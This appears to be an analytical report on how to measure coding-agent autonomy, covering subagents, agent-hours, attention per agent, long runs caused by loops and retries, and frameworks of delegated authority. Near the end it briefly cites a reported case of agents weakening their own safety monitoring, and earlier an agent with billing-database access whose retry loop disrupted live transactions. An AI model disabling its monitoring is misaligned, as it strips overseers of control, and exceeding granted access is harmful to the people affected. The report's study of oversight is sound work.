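To calculate tool calls per turn for the example, an analyst must decide whether the main agent's instruction to a subagent counts as a new message. In Codex, the main agent starts each subagent with a message describing its job and may send it more work later, as *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) explains. A subagent's log therefore looks much like the log of an agent that a person instructed.

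The same question applies to reports from subagents. In Claude Code, background subagents return their results in a later turn of the main agent, so the main agent in the example could restart up to four times without a human message.

| Rule | Turns | Tool calls per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Only human messages start a turn | 1 | 172 |
| Instructions to subagents also start turns | 5 | 34.4 |
| Instructions and subagents' reports both start turns | up to 9 | 19.1 |
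| Only the main agent's log counts | 1 | 12 |

If the count is supposed to measure work without human direction, an agent's instruction to a subagent should not reset it, because no person decided anything when the subagents started. Resetting it would also make delegating to more agents look like closer supervision, since a single agent that made all 172 calls would score 172, while the same work split among subagents scores 34.4.

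It is still reasonable to record the handovers, because a main agent may reject a bad report. In the system that Wu, Liu and colleagues built, a verifier also checks each report before the main agent receives it. The verifier is the same model with different instructions, so it may miss the same mistakes as the subagent. Such checks belong in a separate figure, like approvals by automated reviewers. Resetting the count also makes sense for a different measure, namely how long each agent keeps working on its own instructions. In the example, that is 40 calls for a subagent.

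A developer's response to a permission prompt during the run counts as human input, but only for the agent that requested permission. Suppose the developer approves a command from one subagent after its 20th call. The other three continue without any input, so the longest unprompted chain is still 52. Resetting the count for the whole run would wrongly treat those three as supervised. The approval can also reduce later oversight because, according to the handbook, a permission that lasts beyond one call applies to the whole session, including the main agent.

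The harness determines whether an analyst can apply any of these rules. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven systems, found that Codex arranges its agents in a tree and gives messages between agents their own record type, which should let an analyst trace every subagent back to a human message. In OpenClaw, each subagent gets its own session, so the example would appear as five sessions. METR warns that model-written messages in Claude Code transcripts may be indistinguishable from ones a person typed, although a check of 100 messages from its most advanced user found no obvious errors.

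### The same tasks with and without subagents

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on how much subagents change the counts. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, they gave 354 coding tasks to Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, once with subagents available and once without, keeping the model, prompt and time budget the same.

The table shows four of the study's 15 comparisons. In RepoZero, agents rebuild existing code in another programming language. LoopsBench contains the longest projects in the study.

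| Agent and benchmark | Shell calls, without → with | Clock time (min) | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, LoopsBench | 145 → 506 | 17.7 → 18.8 | 21.4% → 25.0% |
| Claude Code, LoopsBench | 107 → 792 | 74.8 → 91.5 | 7.1% → 21.4% |
| Kimi Code, LoopsBench | 121 → 618 | 52.7 → 55.8 | 25.0% → 25.0% |
| Claude Code, RepoZero | 23 → 232 | 29.0 → 39.3 | 42.7% → 26.7% |

One setting multiplied the number of shell calls by 3.5 to 10, although each task still began with a single prompt. Success didn't rise in proportion, and Claude Code solved fewer tasks on RepoZero. The gains on LoopsBench are uncertain because each agent attempted only 28 tasks there. If a vendor's total tool calls per human message rose tenfold after an update, the update could have only made subagents more common.

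Wu, Liu and colleagues call the total of 172 a "sequential-equivalent cost", meaning the steps the run would need if all its actions happened one after another. But a single agent given the same task might take far fewer steps, because subagents often explore the same files or repeat each other's work. On LoopsBench, Codex needed fewer than a third as many shell calls without subagents.

Subagents did not usually save time either. Average running time rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Anthropic's February 2026 study listed subagents among the factors that shorten turns, which is true when the parts of a task are independent. Kimi reports that its subagents cut running time by a factor of up to 4.5 in broad web searches, where many lookups can run in parallel. Coding tasks have more steps that depend on earlier ones, and the results have to be combined. Li, Li and colleagues ran the agents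 at their highest reasoning effort, with settings that encouraged subagents, so everyday runs may differ.

The number of subagents can mean the total created or the most running at once, and the two counts can rank agents differently. On the hardest LoopsBench tasks, Claude Code created an average of 134 subagents and had at most about 25 running at once, while Kimi Code created 67 and had at most about 37 running. In about a quarter of Codex runs, the main agent created subagents but never had two running at once, although it could still do its own work while one ran.

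### OpenAI's study of Codex

The largest public figures on parallel agents come from *The Shift to Agentic AI*, OpenAI's June 2026 study of Codex use. Johnston and colleagues calculated each person's daily running time by adding up the interactive turns that person started that day. They counted overlapping turns separately, so one person's daily total can exceed 24 hours. They included pauses of up to 30 minutes within a turn but excluded scripted runs.

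On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex that day had turns running for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day. About one active employee in 100 ran more than this, though the figure is sometimes described as a peak. *How agents are transforming work* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study, reports more cautiously that such users regularly exceeded 60 hours. The 99th percentile had grown by nearly 88% since April 7, so it must have been about 38 hours then.

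The researchers also measured how many agents each person ran at once during the week before June 11:

| Users | Never ran two turns at once | Ran five or more at some point |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | 10.7% | 28.6% |
| Individuals on personal plans | 63.9% | – |
| Users at other organizations | 67.4% | – |

Most outside users who ran agents in parallel never had more than two at once. More than 10% of all Codex users managed three or more agents at some point each week.

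These shares describe each person's busiest moment of the week. Two turns count as simultaneous if they overlap for more than 30 seconds, so a person who had five agents running at once for one minute that week is among the 28.6%. People who send more messages also have more chances to reach five. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many agents a typical employee runs in a typical hour, and the median of 2.5 hours a day suggests that the number is often zero.

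Johnston and colleagues assign each person the turns "they initiate", which could mean only the turns a person started or also those started by the person's agents. Under the narrower reading, the example run adds 45 minutes to the developer's total, because the main agent's 30-minute wait is just short enough to count. Under the broader reading, it adds 165 minutes, and the developer has five agents running after typing one message. The researchers describe people who assign tasks in several threads and monitor them, so the figures probably reflect mostly human-started turns. Publishing separate figures for human-started and agent-started turns would settle the question.

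### Parallel work in Copilot and Cursor

Overlap within a turn looks much smaller in GitHub Copilot. Liu and colleagues found some overlap between model calls in 63.3% of turns, but in those turns the median number of calls running at once was 1.15 and the 90th percentile was 1.4. The example run would average 3.0 by agent time. Overlap also tended to occur in the middle of a turn, as it does in the example, because the first step sets up the work and the last step needs all the results.

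The shallow overlap in Copilot is compatible with the five simultaneous agents at OpenAI, because Liu and colleagues measured model calls within one turn, while Johnston and colleagues measured turns in different threads. If a developer has three separate sessions open, only Johnston and colleagues' figure includes the overlap between them. Liu and colleagues' figure also misses some overlap between agents, since a subagent that is waiting for a test to finish has no model call in progress.

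Cursor reports that 81% of its editor's power users used subagents on June 29, 2026, compared with 15% of users in the median band. This was the widest gap for any feature. Hollick, in *The asymmetry of token consumption*, reports that 40.4% of the most engaged users had themselves opened a new chat while at least two other agents were running, compared with 3.1% of users between the median and the 90th percentile.

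The gap in subagent use is partly a result of how Cursor defines the groups. It sorts people by the number of tokens their agents use, and subagents use many tokens. In tests by Li, Li and colleagues, making subagents available multiplied token use by 1.41 to 3.31, depending on the product. A person just below the power-user threshold could therefore cross it by using subagents for the same work as before. But this effect is unlikely to explain all of a gap as wide as 81% to 15%.

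Subagent use also depends on product defaults. In the tests reported in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Codex did not use subagents unless the prompt allowed them, whereas Claude Code can launch them without being asked. Two people who delegate in the same way with different products could therefore have very different rates of subagent use.

### What 60 agent-hours can contain

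Sixty agent-hours in a day equals two and a half agents running around the clock, or six agents running through a 10-hour working day. The total does not show how long any agent ran without human input. The table gives four ways to reach the same total, assuming the developer sends messages only during the working day.

| How the 60 hours arise | Human messages | Average time between messages |
|---|---|---|
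| 720 turns of 5 minutes | 720 | 50 seconds |
| 240 turns of 15 minutes | 240 | 2.5 minutes |
| 30 messages that each start four subagents for 30 minutes | 30 | 20 minutes |
| 6 turns of 10 hours | 6 | 100 minutes |

OpenAI's data would place two people at the same point even if they supervise their agents very differently. One sends 240 messages, directing agents all day, and none of those agents works alone for more than 15 minutes. The other sends six messages, and might write them before dinner and read the results the next morning.

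The first row is close to physically impossible. The average turn lasted 4.3 minutes in the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected from 43 developers. At that length, 60 hours would take about 840 turns, or one every 43 seconds. The people at OpenAI's 99th percentile therefore probably have much longer turns than those developers, or many turns they did not type themselves. Some of the extra length could be time spent waiting at permission prompts.

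Agent-hours can also accumulate quickly without producing much. In one test, Li, Li and colleagues gave Kimi Code 40 minutes to rebuild a command-line program. After 17.5 minutes, the main agent launched 20 subagents and waited for all of them to finish. Two finished, and the time limit stopped the other 18. The run used more than seven agent-hours, and its program passed 92 of 440 tests.

OpenAI's researchers already had the timing of every turn, so OpenAI could resolve much of the ambiguity by publishing the number of turns and the median turn length for people near the 99th percentile.

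### Attention per agent

Even a list of turn lengths would not show how closely a person watched each agent. Attention per agent is the time a person spends directing or checking agents, divided by the agent-hours. Because a person has only 60 minutes of attention per hour, attention per agent is at most 60/c minutes per agent-hour when an average of c agents are running. In the example, the average is 3.0, so the limit is 20 minutes per agent-hour, even if the developer watches the screen throughout.

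METR's study of seven of its own staff in January 2026 allows the same calculation for real users. While any agents were running, the person with the most parallel work averaged at least 2.74 agents, including subagents, and the person with the least averaged 1.07. They could have given each agent-hour at most about 22 and 56 minutes of attention, respectively. An OpenAI employee with 71 agent-hours and a 10-hour working day could have given each agent-hour at most about 8.5 minutes. The median employee, with 2.5 agent-hours, could have given them full attention.

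These are upper limits, and actual attention may be much lower. METR estimated it by dividing the day into 10-minute windows and counting each window in which the person typed at least one message. For one part of its analysis, METR split the 10 minutes equally among all the sessions the person typed in during that window. By this method, a developer who sends only the opening message of the example run gives it 10 minutes of attention, or 4.4 minutes per agent-hour. Typing in a second session during the same window would halve that. The method is crude because it counts a message that takes ten seconds to type as ten minutes of attention and omits any window the person spends only reading.

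The average also doesn't show how people divide their attention. Suppose six agents each run for 10 hours while one developer works for 10 hours. The developer could check on each agent for 10 minutes every hour, or watch one agent all day and ignore the other five. The average is 10 minutes per agent-hour in both cases, but in the second case 50 of the 60 agent-hours have no supervision.

A user's attention can also limit how much the agents run. METR's heaviest user often had more than ten terminal sessions open to monitor several agents, but averaged only 2.32 main agents running. Most of the open sessions had presumably finished or were waiting for a reply.

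## Long runs as a sign of failure

An unsupervised agent may run for an hour because the task needs an hour or because it cannot get past an error. Tool calls per turn and turn duration rise in both cases.

### How a failure lengthens a run

Suppose the agent in the auth.ts example edits the code and reruns the tests, which fail again. The error enters the history, and the model usually requests more tool calls, perhaps to reread the file, edit it again and rerun the tests. The turn continues until the tests pass, the model stops without a fix, or the run reaches a limit.

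Each retry costs more than the one before because the model rereads a longer history. Zhu and colleagues priced the logs of their 43 developers at the vendors' list prices and found that rereading earlier history made up 59.5% of the cost, new input 29.2%, and the model's output 11.2%.

Prices for recent Claude Opus models were $0.50 per million reread tokens, $6.25 per million new tokens and $25 per million output tokens. If each retry adds 1,800 new tokens and 250 output tokens, those tokens cost 1.75 cents no matter when the retry happens, and only the cost of rereading grows as the run gets longer.

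| History so far | Rereading it | New input and output | Cost of one retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens | 1.0 cent | 1.75 cents | 2.75 cents |
| 100,000 tokens | 5.0 cents | 1.75 cents | 6.75 cents |
| 200,000 tokens | 10.0 cents | 1.75 cents | 11.75 cents |

A retry late in a long run can cost four times as much as the same retry near the start. If a turn starts with 20,000 tokens of history, 9 model calls cost about $0.28 and 36 cost about $1.56, so four times as many calls cost about 5.6 times as much.

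The error message from a failed build adds few tokens to the history. In the Copilot data, Liu and colleagues found that a successful build typically adds about 60 tokens, while a failed one often adds seven to eight times as many, or roughly 450. That is a quarter of the 1,800 tokens that an average call adds. Most of the extra tokens after a failure come from the additional calls.

### Loops, storms and hard tasks

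An agent is in a loop when it keeps making the same call with the same arguments and getting the same error. Sometimes the surrounding program causes the loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) identified 68 infinite-loop failures in agent software, all on repeated paths without a strong limit. Unlimited retries, unlimited tool calls and conversations between agents with no turn limit accounted for 69% of them. In one planning program, the code asks the model for a plan until it can parse the reply, so the loop never ends if the model keeps writing malformed plans. Such a run is long because a programmer left out a limit, so its length is not evidence of the model's independence.

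A retry storm happens when several layers of software each retry the same failed operation. If an agent tries an operation three times, the tool tries each call three times, and the service behind the tool tries each request three times, one failure produces 27 requests. The agent's log shows only three tool calls. If ten subagents depend on the same broken service, they produce 30 tool calls and 270 requests, and the added load can make the service fail more often.

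Chintada, Gantyat and colleagues (2026) describe *ResonAct*, a system that monitors groups of agents while they work. They class timeouts and failed retries as common failures, and only unbounded loops, coordination breakdowns and failures that spread from one part of a system to another as critical. A retry storm can turn a common failure into a critical one.

An agent making slow progress on a hard task can run as long as one stuck in a loop, but its calls and errors change as it rules things out. Run length can't distinguish the two, so an analyst has to look at what changed between one call and the next.

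### Failing turns in Copilot

Liu and colleagues sorted Copilot's turns into six groups by features such as the tools used and the number of model calls and tokens.

| What the turn mostly contains | Share of turns | Median model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated reading and searching of code | 30.5% | 9 |
| A reply with no tools | 20.2% | 1 |
| Reading, editing and building | 19.0% | 5 |
| Other short rounds, mostly reading | 13.2% | 4 |
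| Repeated failures and retries | 9.1% | 36 |
| Terminal commands | 8.1% | 7 |

A typical failing turn had 36 calls, eight times the overall median of 4.5. The researchers describe 36 calls as four times the median, which is true of the largest group, whose median is 9. Each call in the failing turns processed more than 80,000 tokens, so a typical failing turn read about 2.9 million tokens, roughly 13 times as many as a median turn.

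The number of calls helped to define the groups, which is partly why turns in the failing group are long. A turn in which one build failed and the agent fixed it two calls later probably belongs to another group. The 9.1% is therefore best read as the share of turns with long sequences of failures, and the 36 calls do not measure how many calls a single failure adds.

The researchers also published a partial timeline of one failing turn, which had 36 model calls and 35 tool calls. In the eight model calls shown, the agent reads a file, runs a build, fetches the list of errors and runs a terminal command, which fails. It then fetches the errors again, edits a file, rebuilds and runs another command.

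Those eight model calls took 53.5 seconds in total, and the seven successful tool calls took about 1.2 seconds. At that pace, all 36 model calls would take about four minutes, compared with 63 seconds for the median turn. The agent looked for the cause and changed something before trying again, as a competent developer might. The timeline doesn't show whether the turn ended with a working fix.

The group medians give a rough estimate of how much failing turns raise the average. Weighting each group's median by its share of turns gives an average of 8.3 model calls per turn, close to the 8.0 calculated from the dataset's totals. Failing turns contribute 0.091 × 36, or 3.3, of those calls. The other 91% of turns contribute 5.0, so their own average is 5.0 / 0.91, or 5.5.

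| Share of turns with repeated failures | Average model calls per turn |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5 |
| 4.6% (half the actual share) | 6.9 |
| 9.1% (actual) | 8.3 |
| 18.2% (double the actual share) | 11.0 |

The failing turns, one in eleven, therefore raise the average by half and account for about 40% of all model calls. If an outage in a service that builds depend on doubled the share of failing turns, the average would rise by a third, and a reader could mistake the rise for growing autonomy. If a better model halved the share, the average would fall by a sixth. These figures use medians in place of means. The failing group's mean is probably higher than its median, which would make the real effect larger.

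### What long runs cost

In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, the median session cost $0.61 at list prices, the mean was $9.70 and the 99th percentile was $178, though people on a subscription would have paid a different amount. The most expensive 1% of sessions, about 43 of them, must have cost at least $7,600 in total, nearly a fifth of the estimated $40,400 for all sessions.

A $178 session is not necessarily a failure. The 99th percentile for requests per session was 137 and the average request cost $1.01, so a session of 137 average requests would cost about $138. Single requests are a better place to look for runaway work. The 99th percentile request cost $9.33, about 28 times the median of $0.33, though a hard task could cost that much as easily as a loop.

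Much larger losses have occurred in business systems. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, relays a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report. A financial company had given an agent write access to its billing databases to reconcile anomalies in its ledger. The agent encountered a corrupted value, the tool for formatting the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct it. It made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions. Churchill's account is third-hand and doesn't name the company.

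Retries that multiplied across agents or services would explain more than 15,000 calls in an hour better than one agent repeating itself. Copilot's median model call takes 5.3 seconds, so a single loop could make about 680 calls in an hour. Reaching 15,000 would require over 20 loops at once, unless many of the calls went to other paid services. Each call also cost about $3.30, roughly 30 times as much as the average model call in Zhu and colleagues' logs.

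A smaller case shows why a surprising bill is weak evidence of failure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent*, reports that Branden Jenkins, who runs the billing company Maxio, found that an agent had used $1,000 of tokens over a weekend. According to Churchill (2026), in *The token wallet that refilled itself*, Jenkins had set the agent's account to charge his card another $1,000 whenever the balance ran out, so the balance did not cap the agent's spending.

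However, the average model call in Zhu and colleagues' logs cost $0.11 and took about 28 seconds, including tool use. At that rate, one agent running continuously for 48 hours would cost about $670, so two agents working normally for that long could have cost more than Jenkins's did.

### Comparing successful and failed runs

Several studies have compared the lengths of successful and failed runs on benchmarks, which check every result. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) examined three coding agents on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs with tests that check each fix. Failed runs were longer for every agent, by 12.6% to 82.5%. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) also found that failed runs were longer on three of four sets of tasks for tool-using agents. In the fourth set, a run ends as soon as the model does anything other than call a tool, so a failing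 agent has less chance to continue.

These comparisons mix easy and hard tasks. Agents fail more often on hard tasks, and hard tasks take more steps even when the agent succeeds. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) separated the effect of task difficulty from that of failure in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, using 9,374 runs in which 19 agents attempted the same 500 bugs. Each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But on the 416 bugs that some agents fixed and others did not, the successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and the failed ones 39.6.

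A small invented example shows how both results can be true:

| Task | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30 steps, succeeds | 20 steps, succeeds |
| Medium | 60 steps, succeeds | 40 steps, fails |
| Hard | 90 steps, fails | 60 steps, fails |

The stronger agent averages 45 steps when it succeeds and 90 when it fails, while the weaker agent averages 20 when it succeeds and 50 when it fails. On the medium task, the only one where one agent succeeds and the other fails, the successful run is longer. Stronger agents take more steps on any given task, partly because they read more code before editing and run more tests.

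That design still compares different agents. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the agent and the task the same by running each of eight models four times on each of the 500 bugs. The most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Success rates rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off, while agents in the expensive runs viewed and edited the same files more often. Some extra work helps, but an agent that has already spent an unusual amount on a task gains little by spending more.

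Models also differ in how soon they stop on a task they can't do. All eight models used more tokens on the 100 bugs that none of them fixed than on the 230 that all of them fixed. GPT-5 used less than half a million extra tokens per bug, and Kimi K2 used about two million.

The length of a failed run depends on the model in other ways too. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test in which agents answer questions by running a chemistry simulator, the typical run took seven or eight steps for all five agents. But the stronger Claude models reached the 24-step limit in over 60% of their failures, while mid-range GPT models mostly failed by answering too early. Gemini Flash 3 reached the limit without an answer on 117 of 200 questions. A rule that flagged long runs would miss most of the GPT models' failures.

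The best way to use run length is probably to compare a run with the same agent's usual runs on similar work. Comparisons across agents are not very informative. In Majgaonkar and colleagues' data, which count each thought, action and result as a separate step, SWE-agent's successful runs averaged 152 steps and OpenHands's failed runs averaged 99. Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may fail differently.

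### Measures of progress

Length alone can't distinguish good runs from bad ones, even on the same task. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared a 37-step run by Claude 4 Sonnet with a 36-step run by GPT-4 on the same bug, in the same harness. Claude made one edit with no syntax errors and fixed the bug. GPT-4 edited the right file many times, caused 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. Measures of what happened during each run would have distinguished them. The table applies four such measures to the auth.ts turn, which succeeded in five tool calls.

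| Measure | Result for auth.ts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated-call ratio | 1 in 5 | Counts useful repeats |
| Failed-call share | 1 in 5, or none | A failure can be useful information |
| Tests newly passed per call | 3 / 5 = 0.6 | Needs good tests, and can stay at zero until the end |
| Verified success | Yes | Known only after the run |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formal rule that detects a loop when an agent makes two calls with the same tool and arguments within a set number of steps. Taken literally, the rule would flag the auth.ts turn, because the agent runs the same test command before and after its edit. The agent learns from the second run that the edit worked.

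Reading a file twice can also be useful, such as after an edit or after context compaction has removed the contents from the history. In Bai and colleagues' study, about half of the less efficient models' file actions were repeats on the bugs that every model fixed. The guide also suggests checking whether anything has changed over the last few steps, and this check would not flag the auth.ts turn. But it would flag an agent that is waiting for a slow build, and the rule for identical calls would miss an agent that changes one irrelevant argument each time.

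The share of calls that fail would have clearly separated the Claude and GPT-4 runs, but it depends on what counts as a failure. The first test run in the auth.ts turn succeeded in finding three broken tests, yet many harnesses would log it as an error. An agent that reproduces a bug before fixing it adds failures on purpose, while an agent that never runs the tests can have no failed calls. The measure is most useful for builds and terminal commands, whose success rates in the Copilot data fell to roughly 73%, while reading and searching almost never failed.

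Tests passed per call comes closest to measuring progress, but only where good tests exist. It also favors easy tasks, and a run that spends 50 calls finding a cause and then fixes everything with one edit scores zero until the end. An agent can also pass tests that check too little. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 bugs that no agent solved, though each needed only a small fix. The best agents found the right file every time and wrote changes that passed their own tests, but the changes failed the benchmark's tests, usually because they treated a symptom instead of the cause.

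Checking the result independently, with a separate test suite or a careful reviewer for example, avoids most of these problems. But the check comes too late to stop a bad run, and it doesn't show whether a successful run needed all its steps. A useful combined measure is tool calls per verified success, counting the calls from failed runs. An agent that makes 400 calls over ten tasks and solves eight uses 50 calls per success. If it solves only five with the same number of calls, the figure rises to 80, while the average per turn stays at 40.

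Monitoring software that combines several of these signals during a run still makes many mistakes. Chintada and colleagues tested theirs on two groups of agents built on small open models. On one benchmark with one of the models, it detected every failing run but also flagged 73% of the healthy ones. It was right in 82.9% of its alarms, but these figures imply that about 78% of the runs were failing, so an alarm on every run would have been right nearly as often.

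Everyday work has no benchmark to show whether it succeeded, so companies often count output instead. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of tokens that 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains used each week with the number of commits they made. When an engineer's token use doubled from one week to another, commits rose by only about 10%. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th.

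Failing runs could explain some of that spread, but the study found no clear sign of it. The share of commits that fixed bugs did not rise after weeks in which an engineer used unusually many tokens for the output, though one might expect a rise if the agents had been struggling. In 89% of survey responses about a coding agent, technical staff said they had used it that week for something besides writing code, such as research or planning. Commit counts can't show whether that work succeeded.

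## Run length and delegated authority

An agent's delegated authority is what it may decide and cause without asking. It depends on which decisions the agent makes, what it may access, whether anyone can undo its actions, and who checks the result.

In the auth.ts example, the developer decided which tests to fix and the agent decided how. This division of decisions is separate from the agent's action space, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as the tools, permissions and systems within the agent's reach. The paper defines autonomy separately, as how independently the agent acts.

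*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives examples of irreversible actions, such as executing a trade, deleting a database or sending an email to an outsider. Drafting the email is reversible. A manager's approval doesn't make a sent email retrievable, because reversibility is a property of the action and doesn't depend on who authorized it (*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, 2026).

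Some results are much easier to check than others. A computer can check a formal proof, so the person delegating it needs little trust in the agent, while open-ended research requires either a trusted agent or extensive review.

Tomašev and colleagues list a task's expected duration separately from its criticality, the access it requires, how easily someone can verify it and whether anyone can reverse it. A long task can therefore rank low on all the others.

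### Frameworks that define autonomy

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts the many proposed scales of autonomy by whether they are based on the agent's performance, the agent's role or the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its scale on the user's role and defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement.

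| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Supplies credentials, removes obstacles and signs off on consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

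The researchers describe one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools, computer and request, to show that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised all day has high autonomy and low agency.

The scale therefore covers who decides and who checks, but not what the agent can access. Testers in the pilot of Wu and colleagues' survey also found its options difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers replaced it with a five-point scale running from close supervision to independent work.

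Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy depends on how much an agent can change its environment and on whether that environment is simulated, physical or "mediated" (the agent acts through people).

| System | Autonomy (0–5) | Efficacy (0–5) | Goal complexity (0–5) |
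|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score, so a scale that measured only autonomy would not show that Claude can send instructions to other software, while the worst AlphaGo can do is lose a game.

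The efficacy scale fits office and coding agents less well than it fits cars. A bank transfer made through software is neither simulated nor physical, and the agent makes it without a human intermediary. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the levels as rough heuristics that need refinement.

They also suggest the number of steps in a plan as an approximate measure of goal complexity. If they are right, the number of tool calls gives some indication of how difficult the goal is, which their framework treats separately from autonomy.

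*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses "autonomous" more strictly, only for agents over which nobody retains authority. Under this definition, a self-driving car is delegated rather than autonomous if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, by contrast, place Waymo's car one step below full autonomy. Under the stricter definition, a 30-hour coding run is as fully delegated as a five-second one, provided someone can still stop it.

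### The argument from run length

People who read run length as a measure of authority rely on an argument with three steps:

1. Longer runs mean fewer human inputs per unit of work.
2. Fewer human inputs leave more decisions to the agent.
3. More decisions give the agent more authority.

Each step is plausible, and each holds only under certain conditions.

### Human inputs per unit of work

If work is measured in tool calls, longer runs involve fewer messages per unit of work by definition. Going from 8 to 16 calls per turn, for example, halves the number of messages per call.

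The claim can fail if the unit of comparison is a finished task. Suppose one agent makes 40 calls per turn and needs three turns to fix a bug, while another makes 10 calls per turn and fixes the same bug in one. The first agent has longer runs but needs three human messages instead of one.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) instead measures autonomy per task. It counts human interventions on the tasks an agent completes successfully, and reports the share of tasks the agent completes with no more than a given number of interventions. An intervention is an approval that a data-flow security policy would require, and the researchers assume the person would grant it.

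Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks. It finishes four with no intervention, three with one intervention each, and one with five, and it fails the other two. The total is eight interventions. The completion rate is 40% with no interventions allowed, 70% with at most one, and 80% with at most five. These figures would stay the same if every task took twice as many tool calls.

Feng and colleagues propose a similar test. The agent first attempts a benchmark alone, and a standby user then helps a little more in each round until the agent reaches a set success rate. The agent's autonomy level depends on how much help it needed. Both methods need tasks with a clear test of success, which everyday work usually lacks, so a vendor can't just apply them to its logs.

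### Decisions settled in advance

Instructions differ in how many decisions they leave to the agent. "Improve the login page" leaves almost all of them open, while a two-page specification may leave almost none. An agent could make 60 tool calls in response to either, so run length alone does not show how much authority the user delegated.

*The Work Behind Delegation*, which draws on 19 experienced developers and on public Reddit discussions among developers, found that developers manage the demands of supervision partly by concentrating their effort in planning and partly by turning guidance they would otherwise repeat into reusable material. This guidance settles decisions in later runs without adding human messages to the log.

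*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes its three highest levels of autonomy as successive transfers of control, from supervision during the run to policies people set beforehand, and then to delegated authority. If people send fewer messages during runs, they could therefore be keeping most of their control but exercising it earlier.

Survey questions can build in the assumption that larger tasks bring more discretion. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) includes a survey question about how much scope and decision-making developers are comfortable delegating. The answer options range from small tasks where the developer keeps all the decisions, to large tasks where the agent makes substantial implementation decisions, to open-ended work. No option fits a developer who likes to hand over a large task with every decision already settled.

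Many of the decisions that remain are trivial. An agent that writes a thousand lines of code chooses hundreds of variable names, and the user may never look at any of them. Choosing the database that will store customer records is only one decision, but it can constrain a company for years.

The best evidence on whether the user or the agent makes the decisions comes from Anthropic's June 2026 study of interactive Claude Code sessions. A classifier model read each session's transcript and listed the meaningful decisions. It sorted them into planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done, and execution decisions, such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude.

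Users make about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions on average, but these figures do not combine into a single measure of authority. If a session contains 10 planning and 30 execution decisions, the average user makes 7 + 6 = 13 of the 40, or about a third. If it contains 10 of each, the user makes 7 + 2 = 9 of 20, or 45%. The overall share therefore depends on how finely the classifier divides the execution work. That share also counts choosing a file name the same as choosing a database if the classifier considers both meaningful.

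Run length varied with the share of decisions made by users and by Claude. Turns had about 8 actions in sessions where users made over 80% of execution decisions, and about 16 in sessions where Claude made over 80% of planning decisions. This comparison is fairly sound because the researchers counted actions from the structure of the session, separately from the classifier's analysis of the content.

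Run length therefore rises with the agent's share of the decisions, but only loosely. The proportional gap between novice and expert sessions is slightly larger, at 5 versus 12 actions per prompt. A session with 12 actions per prompt could belong to an expert who gave precise directions or to someone who let Claude do most of the planning.

Individual habits add to the uncertainty. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the autonomy that developers reported giving their agents varied much more between developers than between development activities.

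The number of user inputs can also change while the agent's authority hardly does. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn revenue by itself with one that first needs a simple approval from the user. They argue that the two pose similar risks in practice.

Instructions can also leave open questions that their writer thought they had settled. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases OpenAI disclosed that October, in which agents interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

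### Four hard cases

Even when an agent makes more decisions, how much authority it has depends on what those decisions can affect. The table describes four invented runs with plausible lengths.

| Run | Length | Decisions left to the agent | What it can touch | Can anyone undo it? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformat 400 files in an isolated copy | 400 calls, 20 minutes | Almost none, because style rules fix the result | The copy | Yes, by deleting the copy | The developer, before using the files |
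| Move money | 1 call, 3 seconds | Depends on the request | A bank account | Often not | Perhaps nobody until the next statement |
| Watch server logs overnight | 96 calls, 8 hours | Whether an entry deserves an alert | Log files, which it can only read | Nothing to undo | Whoever receives the alerts |
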